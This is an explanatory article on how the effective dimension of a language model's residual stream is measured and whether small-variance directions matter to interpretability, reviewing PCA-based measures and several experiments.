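# Does low effective dimension in a model's activations limit what interpretability can recover?

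## What the residual stream is and how its effective dimension is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers use these to try to work out what the model has represented and how it arrives at its output. A single activation may have several thousand coordinates, but over many texts, activations usually vary a lot along some directions in this space and very little along others. The effective dimension is a single number that measures how many directions they vary substantially along.

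Several formulas are called effective dimension, and they can give values as different as 1 and 91 for the same activations. A few directions are easier to study than thousands, but a low value doesn't necessarily make the model easier to understand, because a direction along which activations barely vary may still strongly affect the model's output.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). An embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, in which several attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position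 separately.

As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each block reads the vector through a linear map and adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The residual stream at a token position is this running sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the sum into a score for each possible next token. The width of the stream, d, is the same at every layer. It is 768 in the 12-layer transformers that Oskin (2026) trained for *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

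Every block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior. The architecture therefore doesn't favor any individual coordinate, which is why researchers study directions instead. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. What a layer writes along some set of directions stays there until another layer removes it, so two layers can exchange information along directions that the others leave alone. Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models, the embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, leaving most of the rest free for the layers in between.

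"Free" here means available, and they expected the space to be in heavy demand. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding feed-forward blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons in total as the residual stream has dimensions. This is a reason to expect a crowded stream, so the low effective dimensions measured in it need explaining.

### Directions, variance and principal components

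A direction is a vector u of length 1. The position of an activation x along u is the dot product u·x, the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. If we run the model on a large sample of text and record x at one layer for every token, the values of u·x will scatter around a mean. Their variance is the average squared distance from that mean. In a small-variance direction, activations for very different tokens have almost the same position.

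Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations have the most variance, then the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on until it has d perpendicular directions. These are the principal components, PC1, PC2 and onward, and their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … make up the spectrum. The λs are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. The square root of each variance is a standard deviation, σᵢ = √λᵢ. Up to a constant factor that cancels out of every formula below, the σs are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the activations minus their mean.

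A PCA spectrum describes one model's activations at one layer on one body of text, and the variances change with the text. PCA also uses only the activations, not the weights that later layers apply to them. Variance therefore measures how widely activations spread along a direction, but not how that spread affects later layers.

### Probes, interventions and dictionaries

Linear probes can provide information that the variances leave out. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and its weights define a direction in activation space. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) trained probes at every layer of seven language models to distinguish prompts about short time horizons from prompts about long ones. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but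 not that the model uses it.

Steering changes an activation along a chosen direction while the model is running, and the later layers then use the changed activation. When Gupta and Shenk steered activations from the short-horizon end towards the long-horizon end, on prompts that explicitly named a time scale, the median probability that a final-layer probe gave to "long" rose from 0.017 to 1.00. Patching, a related intervention, copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.

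A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry represents one meaningful feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses dictionaries with four times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 active at a time. Training penalizes squared reconstruction error, so directions in which the activations vary widely strongly influence what an SAE learns.

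Many of the experiments also need to measure how much an intervention on the activations damages the model. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. If an intervention raises perplexity, the model has lost something it needed for prediction.

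### Four measures of effective dimension

The most common measure counts principal components up to a variance threshold p:

k(p) = the smallest k for which (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / Σλᵢ ≥ p

Here Σ means a sum over all d components. Mechanistic Validity's *E06 — PCA Dimensionality*, one of a set of instruments for analysing circuits in models, reports the count at 90% and 95% of the variance. It treats a count far below d as a sign that an attention head performs a simple projection, but warns that the count does not establish whether the top directions matter for the task. The count depends on where the running total crosses the threshold, so it is unaffected by how the remaining variance is distributed. In *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, Del Giudice (2020) places cut-offs of 80% or 90% among "simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb".

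The other three measures need no threshold. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when all the variance is in a single direction. Because the variances are squared in the denominator, the largest ones have most of the influence, and a long tail of small variances adds little.

Stable rank goes further that way and compares the total variance with the largest variance alone:

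stable rank = Σλᵢ / λ₁

The stable rank appeals to mathematicians because, unlike the ordinary rank, it does not jump when one entry of a matrix changes slightly (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). It depends only on the total variance and the largest variance in the spectrum, regardless of how the remaining variance is distributed. It is never greater than the participation ratio.

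The effective rank dates from 2007, when Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, so that signal-processing algorithms could minimise it by ordinary numerical methods. Their recipe starts from the standard deviations. Divide each by their sum to get shares, take the entropy of the shares, and exponentiate:

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

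Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the measure depends on how even the whole spectrum is. It ranges from 1, when there is only one direction, to the ordinary rank, when all the non-zero σs are equal. Computing the shares from σ rather than λ gives small-variance directions much larger shares, because a direction with 900 times the variance of another has only 30 times its standard deviation.

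Papers use the term "effective rank" loosely, which misleads readers. Del Giudice computes an entropy index from the variances, and some papers on transformers compute "effective rank" from squared singular values, which amounts to the same thing. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors also use the name for the stable rank. Two papers can therefore correctly report effective ranks for the same activations that differ by an order of magnitude.

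### A worked example

Take 100 dimensions. One direction has variance 900 and each of the other 99 has variance 1, so the total is 999.

PC1 accounts for 900/999, or 90.1%, of the variance, so a 90% threshold keeps only that component. A 99% threshold requires 989.01 units of variance. Each component after PC1 adds one unit to PC1's 900, so reaching this threshold takes 90 more components, for a total of 91.

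The participation ratio is 999² / (900² + 99), which is 998,001 / 810,099, or about 1.23. The stable rank is 999/900, about 1.11. For the effective rank, the standard deviations are 30 and ninety-nine 1s, with a sum of 129. PC1 has a share of 30/129 ≈ 0.233, and each of the others has 1/129 ≈ 0.0078. The entropy comes to 0.339 from PC1 and 3.730 from the other 99 together, and exp(4.069) is about 58. (The same recipe applied to variances would give about 2.2.)

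The last column below repeats the calculation with the largest variance raised to 9,000 and everything else left as it was.

| Measure | Largest variance 900 | Largest variance 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 91 | 10 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio | 1.23 | 1.02 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 58 | 21 |

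The 99 small-variance directions have the same variance in both columns, yet the 99% count falls from 91 to 10 and the effective rank from 58 to 21. All of these measures work with shares of a total, so a direction can drop out of the count because another direction grew. Conversely, deleting the large direction from the first case lowers the ordinary rank from 100 to 99 but raises the stable rank from 1.11 to 99. Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this shape to prove that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, which can never happen with ordinary rank.

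### What the measures give on real activations

Spectra from trained networks are less tidy, and the measures still give different results. Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, built a language model around one recurrent layer. Its state is a single vector of 2,496 coordinates, which the network updates at every token, partly by addition. Wang likens this state to a residual stream that accumulates over time instead of over depth. PCA on about 16,000 of these vectors gave a stable rank of 40, a participation ratio of 398, and counts of 1,131 components for 90% of the variance and 2,099 for 99%. As fractions of the width, these range from under 2% to 84%. Wang concludes that the content of the state has not collapsed onto a small subspace. The participation ratio and the component counts support this conclusion, though the stable rank alone could suggest the opposite.

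The same model shows why it matters to subtract the mean first. Its average state vector has length 107, while individual states have a typical length of 132. Comparing the squares of these lengths shows that about 65% of the total squared magnitude lies along one fixed direction, along which every state has roughly the same large offset. If the mean is not subtracted, the stable rank cannot exceed about 1.5.

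In transformers, two measures of effective dimension can even move in opposite directions. Gupta and Shenk computed three measures at each layer of their seven models. In five of the models, the participation ratio and the stable rank fell to nearly 1 in the middle of the network and recovered slightly towards the end, while the effective rank rose with depth. One strong direction plus a broad tail of weaker ones that becomes more even with depth would produce this pattern, as in the 100-dimension example. They also tried an estimator that compares each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest, and got roughly 10 to 16 dimensions. This estimator measures intrinsic dimension, which Del Giudice warns against treating as a variant of effective dimension. A tightly coiled curve, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many perpendicular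 directions its coils pass through.

Published figures for the residual stream therefore cover almost the whole possible range. Oskin found participation ratios of about 10 in the middle layers of his 768-wide models and 70 or more at the last layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, report effective ranks of around 90% of the full width for residual streams, and around 60% for the outputs of attention blocks before these are added to the stream. They used Roy and Vetterli's formula, which uses unsquared singular values, and excluded activations with norms more than five standard deviations from the mean. Both choices raise the figure. They don't make it wrong, but it and a participation ratio near 1 are not competing estimates of the same quantity.

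### Three meanings of "unused"

Describing the leftover directions as unused turns a measure of variance into a claim about the model. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) does this in its definitions, where it calls the number of components needed to reach a variance threshold near 100% the number of "effective dimensions used by the model". "Unused" could mean at least three different things, with different consequences.

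If every activation in the sample has the same position along a direction, λ for that direction is zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can then change the weights that read from the direction at will without changing the network's outputs on that data. The paper adds that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, will tend to push those weights to zero, in which case new variation along that direction in other text would also have no effect on the model. This is the strongest sense of "unused" and would justify dropping the direction, at least for text like the sample. According to the paper, however, real activations never meet this condition exactly, because measured variances are never precisely zero.

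Far more often, a direction varies a little. How much this variation affects the output depends on the model's sensitivity, which is how much the output changes for a fixed-size change along the direction. To a first approximation, the effect is the direction's standard deviation multiplied by the sensitivity. A direction with standard deviation 1 and sensitivity 30 moves the output as much as one with standard deviation 30 and sensitivity 1, though its variance is 900 times smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to discount small-variance directions. A weight that multiplies a small quantity can change by a larger amount before the output shifts noticeably, so below some noise level such directions barely constrain the network's parameters. But a weight may already be large enough to make up for the small quantity it multiplies. The cut-off for noise is also a choice, and Bushnaq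 and colleagues call where to set it an open problem.

Finally, a direction may vary a great deal without affecting later layers. PCA would still rank it near the top. Detecting the lack of effect requires the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each coordinate of a later state with respect to each coordinate of an earlier one. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies the Jacobians across all layers of Llama 3.1 8B and obtains an effective rank of 6.7, from which it concludes that only about seven of 4,096 input directions survive to the final layer. Training appears to create this bottleneck. In OLMo, another language model, the effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 late in training.

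However, the conclusion that seven directions survive is stronger than the measurement supports. The calculation uses squared singular values, the version of effective rank that gave 2.2 where Roy and Vetterli's gave 58. A result of 6.7 means that a handful of directions dominate the response, but thousands of others could still have small, nonzero effects. The conclusion should also specify which part of the network is reading the directions. Oskin points out that a component perpendicular to every direction the unembedding reads contributes nothing to the prediction if it remains at the end, but attention blocks earlier in the network can still use it.

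When effective dimension is low, the question is whether interpretability can ignore the directions that the measures leave out, or whether those directions carry information the model needs. One view is that a few directions matter most, so a description of the model can focus on the subspace where its activations mostly lie. Wang and colleagues take this approach to attention outputs when they initialize an SAE's dictionary inside that subspace. A second view is that small-variance directions carry essential information, because the model can be highly sensitive to differences that add little to the total variance. A third view is that the low figures are largely an artifact of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan find that PC1 accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers, and they attribute this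 to massive activations.

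## The view that a few directions do most of the work

If the directions with the most variance also have most of the effect on a model's output, researchers can ignore the rest and lose little. The best evidence for this view comes from individual parts of a model, especially its attention blocks, and from individual tasks where researchers know what the model has to keep track of.

### Attention outputs

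Wang and colleagues compared the vectors that an attention block adds to the residual stream, the vectors that a feed-forward block adds, and the residual stream itself after the layer. They collected 10 million vectors of each kind from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,500 out of 4,096, or 61%, compared with 88% for the residual stream. The rank of the attention outputs was almost identical across five repeats on different samples of text.

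Middle layers of other models gave the following effective ranks, as percentages of each model's width:

| Model and text | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, broad Chinese corpus | 58% | 87% | 77% |
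| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs rank below feed-forward outputs in every row. The residual stream is less consistent, and in two rows it ranks below even the attention outputs.

With Roy and Vetterli's formula, a figure near 60% implies that variance falls steeply. In Llama, about a quarter of the attention outputs' standard deviations are less than a hundredth of the largest. None are that small for feed-forward outputs or the residual stream.

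Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs for its predictions. They replaced the attention output at this one layer with its projection onto its top k principal components and let the rest of the model run as usual. Writing L for the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, they calculated

fraction of loss recovered = (L_zero − L_k) / (L_zero − L_original)

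where L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the whole attention output. About 1,600 directions, or 39.1% of the total, were enough to recover 99%. Feed-forward outputs needed 95.3% of their directions to do as well, and the residual stream needed 96.9%.

This test is better evidence than any measure of rank, because it measures the effect on predictions. But 1,600 directions are "a few" only loosely, and far too many to inspect one by one. The test also changed only one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how the small losses would add up if the minor directions were removed from all 32 layers at once.

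### Why attention outputs have low rank

The last step of the attention block is part of the cause. Each block in Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. These numbers, joined end to end, form a vector z of length 4,096. A learned matrix W, the output projection, then turns z into the attention output o = zW.

Take any direction u in the residual stream and let v = Wu. The position of o along u is then z·v, so

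variance of o along u = |v|² × (variance of z along v/|v|)

The first factor measures how strongly W passes on variation in the heads' combined results along the relevant direction, and the second measures how much those results vary along it. If |v| is 0.1, W reduces the variance a hundredfold, however much the heads' results vary. Wang and colleagues calculated both factors for each principal component of o. For the leading components, the variance of o mostly follows that of the heads' results. In the tail of the spectrum, W causes most of the decline.

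Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the heads overlap, though they offer this as an intuition and did not measure it. Each head can write to at most 128 directions of the stream, so 32 heads can cover all 4,096 only if their subspaces don't overlap. Suppose a stream had four dimensions and two heads that could each write to two of them. If both heads wrote along the same direction, at least one of the four would receive nothing. If the heads' directions overlapped only partly, that direction would have a little variance instead of none, which is closer to the measured spectrum.

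### An earlier test on image classifiers

Removing minor directions from every layer at once is a harsher test. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) ran it in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*. They trained 26 copies of VGG13, a convolutional network, to sort small photographs into ten classes. At test time, they projected every hidden layer's output onto its top principal components, using the same variance threshold for every layer.

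Keeping 99.6% of the variance made no detectable difference to accuracy. Keeping 99.9% raised it by 0.17 percentage points, and the paper's explanation is that the removed directions held noise or didn't generalize. In VGG19, a deeper network, a threshold of 99.95% also did no detectable harm, though it kept only about 1,840 of the 5,860 dimensions across all layers. Random subspaces of the same size preserved accuracy less well, so ranking directions by variance helped find the useful ones.

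Richter and colleagues defined a layer's saturation as the fraction of its dimensions kept under such a threshold. They proposed it as a measure that takes little compute and shows, during training, which layers contribute to the result and whether a network is wider than its task requires.

Their results narrowly support the view. When they kept 99% of the variance, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average, so the classifier depended on components that together held only 0.6% of the variance. They found the safe threshold by checking accuracy, because they could not have identified it from the spectrum alone.

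### Tasks that need a known number of dimensions

A theoretical argument also supports low dimension. A model that has to track only a few quantities needs only a few dimensions for them. Researchers can count these quantities in advance if they generate the training data from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can best predict the next one by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these probabilities, which together make up the observer's belief, after every symbol. The probabilities sum to 1, so with three hidden states, two numbers determine the belief, and every possible belief is a point in a triangle.

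For a three-state process called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside this triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that after a transformer is trained to predict the symbols, a linear projection of its final residual stream shows the same fractal.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on several versions of Mess3. Three principal components usually explained over 90% of the variance, and 98% in one version. The main exceptions were processes whose hidden state changes at every step. In one of these, the top three components explained 89% at the end of the network, and it took seven to reach 97%.

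Because so few dimensions mattered, Piotrowski and colleagues could work out much of the model's algorithm. Each earlier symbol contributes a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor for each step back in the sequence. Their theory gives this factor as 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving from one hidden state to a particular other one. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the contributions must alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail to produce this pattern. Models with one head did perform worse on these processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

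*Transformers learn factored representations* extends this to five processes running side by side. Each has three hidden states, so two numbers specify the belief about it. Every token encodes one symbol from each process, but the data doesn't show which part of a token came from which process. A model could track the probability of every combination of hidden states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or it could track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. In a transformer of width 120, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterwards. A model of that width has no room for 242 dimensions, but the result also held at widths up to 480, which is enough room.

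Tracking the processes separately loses no information in that experiment, because they stay independent once the observer knows the token. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so evidence about one process now bears on the others, and ten dimensions are no longer enough for the best prediction. The models still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Under heavier noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, which a description limited to the original ten would miss.

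### The same beliefs in a pretrained model

These transformers were all small, and each learned from a single source of data. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, used Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary pretrained language model. Without training it further, they prompted it with long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. They calculated the ideal belief at many positions and trained linear probes to recover it from the top k principal components of each layer's activations.

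Probes limited to roughly 64 to 128 components, or 3 to 6% of the model's 2,048 dimensions, did almost as well as probes that could use all of them. However, probes limited to a handful of components did worst in the middle layers, where Dai and colleagues think the belief is spread across many directions. Harder inferences also required more components, especially when the symbols gave only weak evidence about the hidden state.

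Some of the information in the leading components also affects the output. Dai and colleagues ran the model on one sequence and replaced the part of an activation in the top eight components with the corresponding part from another sequence. Outside the earliest layers, this could switch the model's prediction to the right one for the other sequence.

Still, the probes needed dozens of components to recover these beliefs well, though two or three numbers are enough to specify them. Ranking by variance narrowed the search from 2,048 directions to about 100, but it didn't isolate the beliefs. The components also came only from activations on symbol sequences, and the same directions might hold a much smaller share of the variance in ordinary text.

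### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in natural text with a fixed line width. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains, compares that count with the line width, and checks whether the next word will fit.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all the tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these 150 averages. Within these six dimensions, the averages lie along one twisting curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1.

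Representing the counts along a straight line would cause two problems. The model would need vectors of very different lengths to keep 150 counts distinguishable despite noise. Comparing two counts would also be difficult, because a linear map can only stretch or shift points on a line. With more dimensions, an attention head can rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, so that the dot product between the two peaks when the line of text is almost full.

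Several heads do this with different offsets, so each is most sensitive to a different number of remaining characters. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of their outputs traces a curve in a plane that contains 92% of the variance among the averages for each number of remaining characters.

Interventions showed that the model uses these subspaces. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the character-count subspace, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also changed where the model broke a line by replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different character count.

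The 95% figure applies only to the averages. Averaging over thousands of different words removes most of the other information in the activations, so these six directions could hold very little of the stream's total variance. The experiment supports the claim that a few directions are enough for this task, but not the claim that they are among the highest-variance directions overall.

### One part and the whole stream

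A careful version of this view is that the output of one component, or the information needed for one task, often fits in a subspace much smaller than the residual stream, and that variance helps researchers find that subspace. Different tasks can use different subspaces, so this doesn't imply that the whole stream has low dimension or that the remaining directions are unused. A stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for 682 mutually perpendicular subspaces of six dimensions each. One attention head in Llama can write to only about 3% of the stream's dimensions, but 32 heads without overlap could cover all of them.

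Wang and colleagues' measurements show this difference within a single layer. Llama's attention outputs have an effective rank of 61% of the width, while the stream that receives them has one of 88%. The stream also contains the feed-forward outputs and the contributions of every earlier layer, which fill directions that this attention block barely uses.

Effective dimension also depends on the text used to measure it. The effective rank of Qwen3-8B's residual stream was 77% of its width on a broad Chinese corpus and 49% on computer code. A subspace that holds nearly all the variance on one narrow kind of text, such as code or strings of symbols from a hidden Markov model, may leave out directions that the same network uses for other kinds of text.

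## The view that small-variance directions carry essential information

The case for small-variance directions starts from simple arithmetic, and the clearest experiments come from small networks whose task the researchers designed themselves.

### The cost of removing a direction

Suppose we remove a direction u from the activations at one layer by replacing each token's position along u with the average position μ and leaving everything perpendicular to u unchanged. This moves a token's activation x by a distance |a|, where a = u·x − μ. The average of a² over all tokens is the variance λ along u.

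We can measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after. This is the average drop in the log-probability of the next token, with each possible token weighted by its original probability. If the original probabilities are accurate, the average divergence equals the rise in the model's loss.

Write D(a) for the divergence that a move of size a causes. D(0) is zero and a KL divergence is never negative, so the curve has its lowest point at a = 0, where its slope is zero. The Taylor expansion around that point therefore has no constant term and no linear term. For small moves,

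D(a) ≈ ½ s a²

where s, the second derivative of D at zero, is the model's sensitivity along u. Averaging over tokens turns a² into λ:

average cost ≈ ½ × variance × sensitivity = ½ λs

Sensitivity is on a squared scale here. If the output responds twice as fast to movement along u, s is four times as large.

A wide direction might have variance 100 and sensitivity 0.001, and a narrow one variance 0.5 and sensitivity 1. Removing the wide direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.001 = 0.05, which raises perplexity by about 5%. Removing the narrow one raises the loss by ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which raises perplexity by about 28%. The narrow direction has 1/200 of the variance, but removing it raises the loss five times as much. If these were the only two directions, a 99% variance threshold would keep only the wide one, which has 99.5% of the variance.

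Small increases in loss also add up. Positions along different principal components are uncorrelated, so if the loss is about as sensitive to these positions for every token, removing several components raises the loss by the sum of their separate increases. Removing a thousand components that each add 0.001 nats would raise the loss by 1 nat, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

The formula assumes that the moves are small and that the model isn't unusually sensitive on just those tokens where a is large. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested the formula's single-token form in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used the Jacobian to calculate how much each next-token score changes per unit step along u, and took s to be the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities. Only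 differences between the changes count, because raising every score equally would leave the predictions unchanged. They then pushed activations along 64 random directions with 14 step sizes, from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed divergence.

Engineers who simulate fluids ran into the same problem. They often need an approximation that needs little computation for a simulation with 100,000 or more variables, and the usual method keeps the directions in which the flow varies most. In some flows, however, small disturbances grow and strongly influence what happens later, so an approximation that omits them forecasts badly. For normally distributed states, *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation* (Otto, Padovan and Rowley, 2022) bounds the error from dropping a single direction by its variance multiplied by the average squared rate at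 which the output responds to it. The paper's method chooses directions using both quantities together. The bound applies to the best possible prediction from the remaining coordinates, so removing a direction from a language model without adjusting the rest of the model could produce a larger error.

### Rare features

Variance is an average over tokens, so a feature that seldom occurs adds little to it, however strongly the model represents it. Suppose a feature moves the activation by 10 along some direction on a fraction q of tokens and has no effect on the others. Its variance is

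q(1 − q) × 10²

A feature of size 10 that is present on one token in 10,000 has a variance of 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 100, or about 0.01. A feature of size 1 that is present on half of all tokens has a variance of 0.25, which is 25 times as large even though the feature is ten times smaller when it occurs.

Rarity also makes the effect of removing a feature harder to detect. If the sensitivity is 0.01, removing the rare feature raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 on each token that has it, equivalent to a 65% rise in perplexity there. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 0.00005, which no ordinary perplexity test would detect. A low-variance direction can therefore matter in two ways. The model may be highly sensitive to it all the time, in which case removing it visibly raises the average loss, or it may matter only on a few tokens. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves in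 unusual situations have to test those situations directly.

### Small components in regression

Statisticians debated whether low-variance directions can be discarded long before anyone applied PCA to transformers. A regression predicts one quantity from several others, and when the predictors are strongly correlated, replacing them with their principal components makes the calculation more stable. Some statisticians recommended routinely dropping the components with the least variance. One textbook defended this by calling nature "tricky, but not downright mean", meaning that those components were unlikely to matter for the prediction. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) responded with four examples in which they did matter.

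The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base at an airport. This height depends on humidity, which shows up near the ground as the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies a lot and the gap varies little. If each had a variance of 1 and their correlation were 0.99, the two principal components would have variances of 1.99 and 0.01, and the gap would account for 0.5% of the total. In eight years of data from Cardiff Airport, with sea-surface temperature as a third predictor, the last component was approximately this gap. It had 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

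Jolliffe took the other examples from published work. In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, the eighth component mattered despite having 0.06% of the variance. In a study that used ten weather variables to predict when the monsoon would begin, the component with the smallest variance was the third most important. An economic regression required a component with 0.04% of the variance. Jolliffe also acknowledged that in the two best-known examples of the method, only large-variance components had seemed to matter, which may have encouraged the rule.

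These cases show that small components can be useful, but not how often a neural network relies on them. The variances of air temperature and dew point don't depend on what a forecaster wants to predict. A network, however, learns its activations at the same time as the weights that act on them, so training could in principle give more variance to whatever matters more.

### Two equally necessary features

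In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a feature's share of the variance reflects its importance to the computation. They trained small networks to compute several independent features of an input and report each through a separate output. They designed the task, so they knew that the network needed every feature and that each feature contributed to exactly one output.

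In the basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard feature depended on four other inputs and was 1 if an odd number of them were on:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining inputs were random noise. The hard feature cannot be determined from any three of its four inputs, since flipping the fourth always changes the answer. The network had four hidden layers, and by the end of training it computed both features essentially perfectly on unseen inputs.

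The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, which had 64 units. By this layer the network had computed both features, and a single linear step turned the activations into the two answers. They measured how much of the variance in these activations each feature alone explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

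When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations on the top two principal components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. When they kept only those two components, the network's accuracy was perfect on the easy feature and no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. When they instead dropped the top components and kept the rest, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

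Four components out of 64 is still few, and anyone who kept ten would have found both features. The experiment shows that variance can rank equally necessary features in a misleading order, but it doesn't show that essential information lies deep in the tail of the spectrum. There is some evidence that the effect grows with the number of features. In networks trained on one easy feature and the hard one, the hard feature appeared along the third component. With two, three and four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth. Extrapolating from these networks, which had at most five features, Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a model with hundreds or thousands of features, the easy ones would completely swamp some of the complex ones in any ordinary plot.

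### Steering along each feature

The variance a feature explains shows only a correlation, so the researchers also tested whether the network used the directions they had found. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the expected activations with the feature present and absent, then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. Moving along the easy feature's direction could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction did the reverse, except that extremely large moves also disturbed answers about the easy feature.

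Much smaller moves were enough to flip the hard answers, as we would expect from the product of variance and squared sensitivity. Suppose a feature is present on half of all inputs and moves the activation by a length ℓ, so its variance is ℓ²/4. To change an output score by Δ over that length, the network must respond at a rate of Δ/ℓ. Multiplying the variance by the square of this rate gives Δ²/4, whatever the length. So if both features change their scores by the same amount and one has a tenth of the variance, the final weights give it ten times the squared sensitivity, and the two are equally important.

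### Why the hard feature gets less variance

Networks learn easy features first, so the gap in variance might depend only on the order of learning. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it well, before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance. Training on the easy feature first made almost no difference, since the network would have learned it first in any case. In the ordinary runs, the easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew most while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

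The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, suppose a feature is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is on. The network could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X" and accept either. Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ, and so do the activations. An easy feature that just copies an input doesn't have these alternatives.

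A network might therefore devote a lot of variance to the information it uses to compute the hard feature and little to the result. To include that information, the researchers measured the variance they could explain from all 16 possible settings of the four relevant inputs. This change alone left a large gap between the features in networks that had learned both together, but the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and sometimes the hard feature explained slightly more variance. The 5% figure thus understates how much of the layer's variance is related to the hard feature. Finding this out required knowing the four relevant inputs in advance, which researchers don't for a language model.

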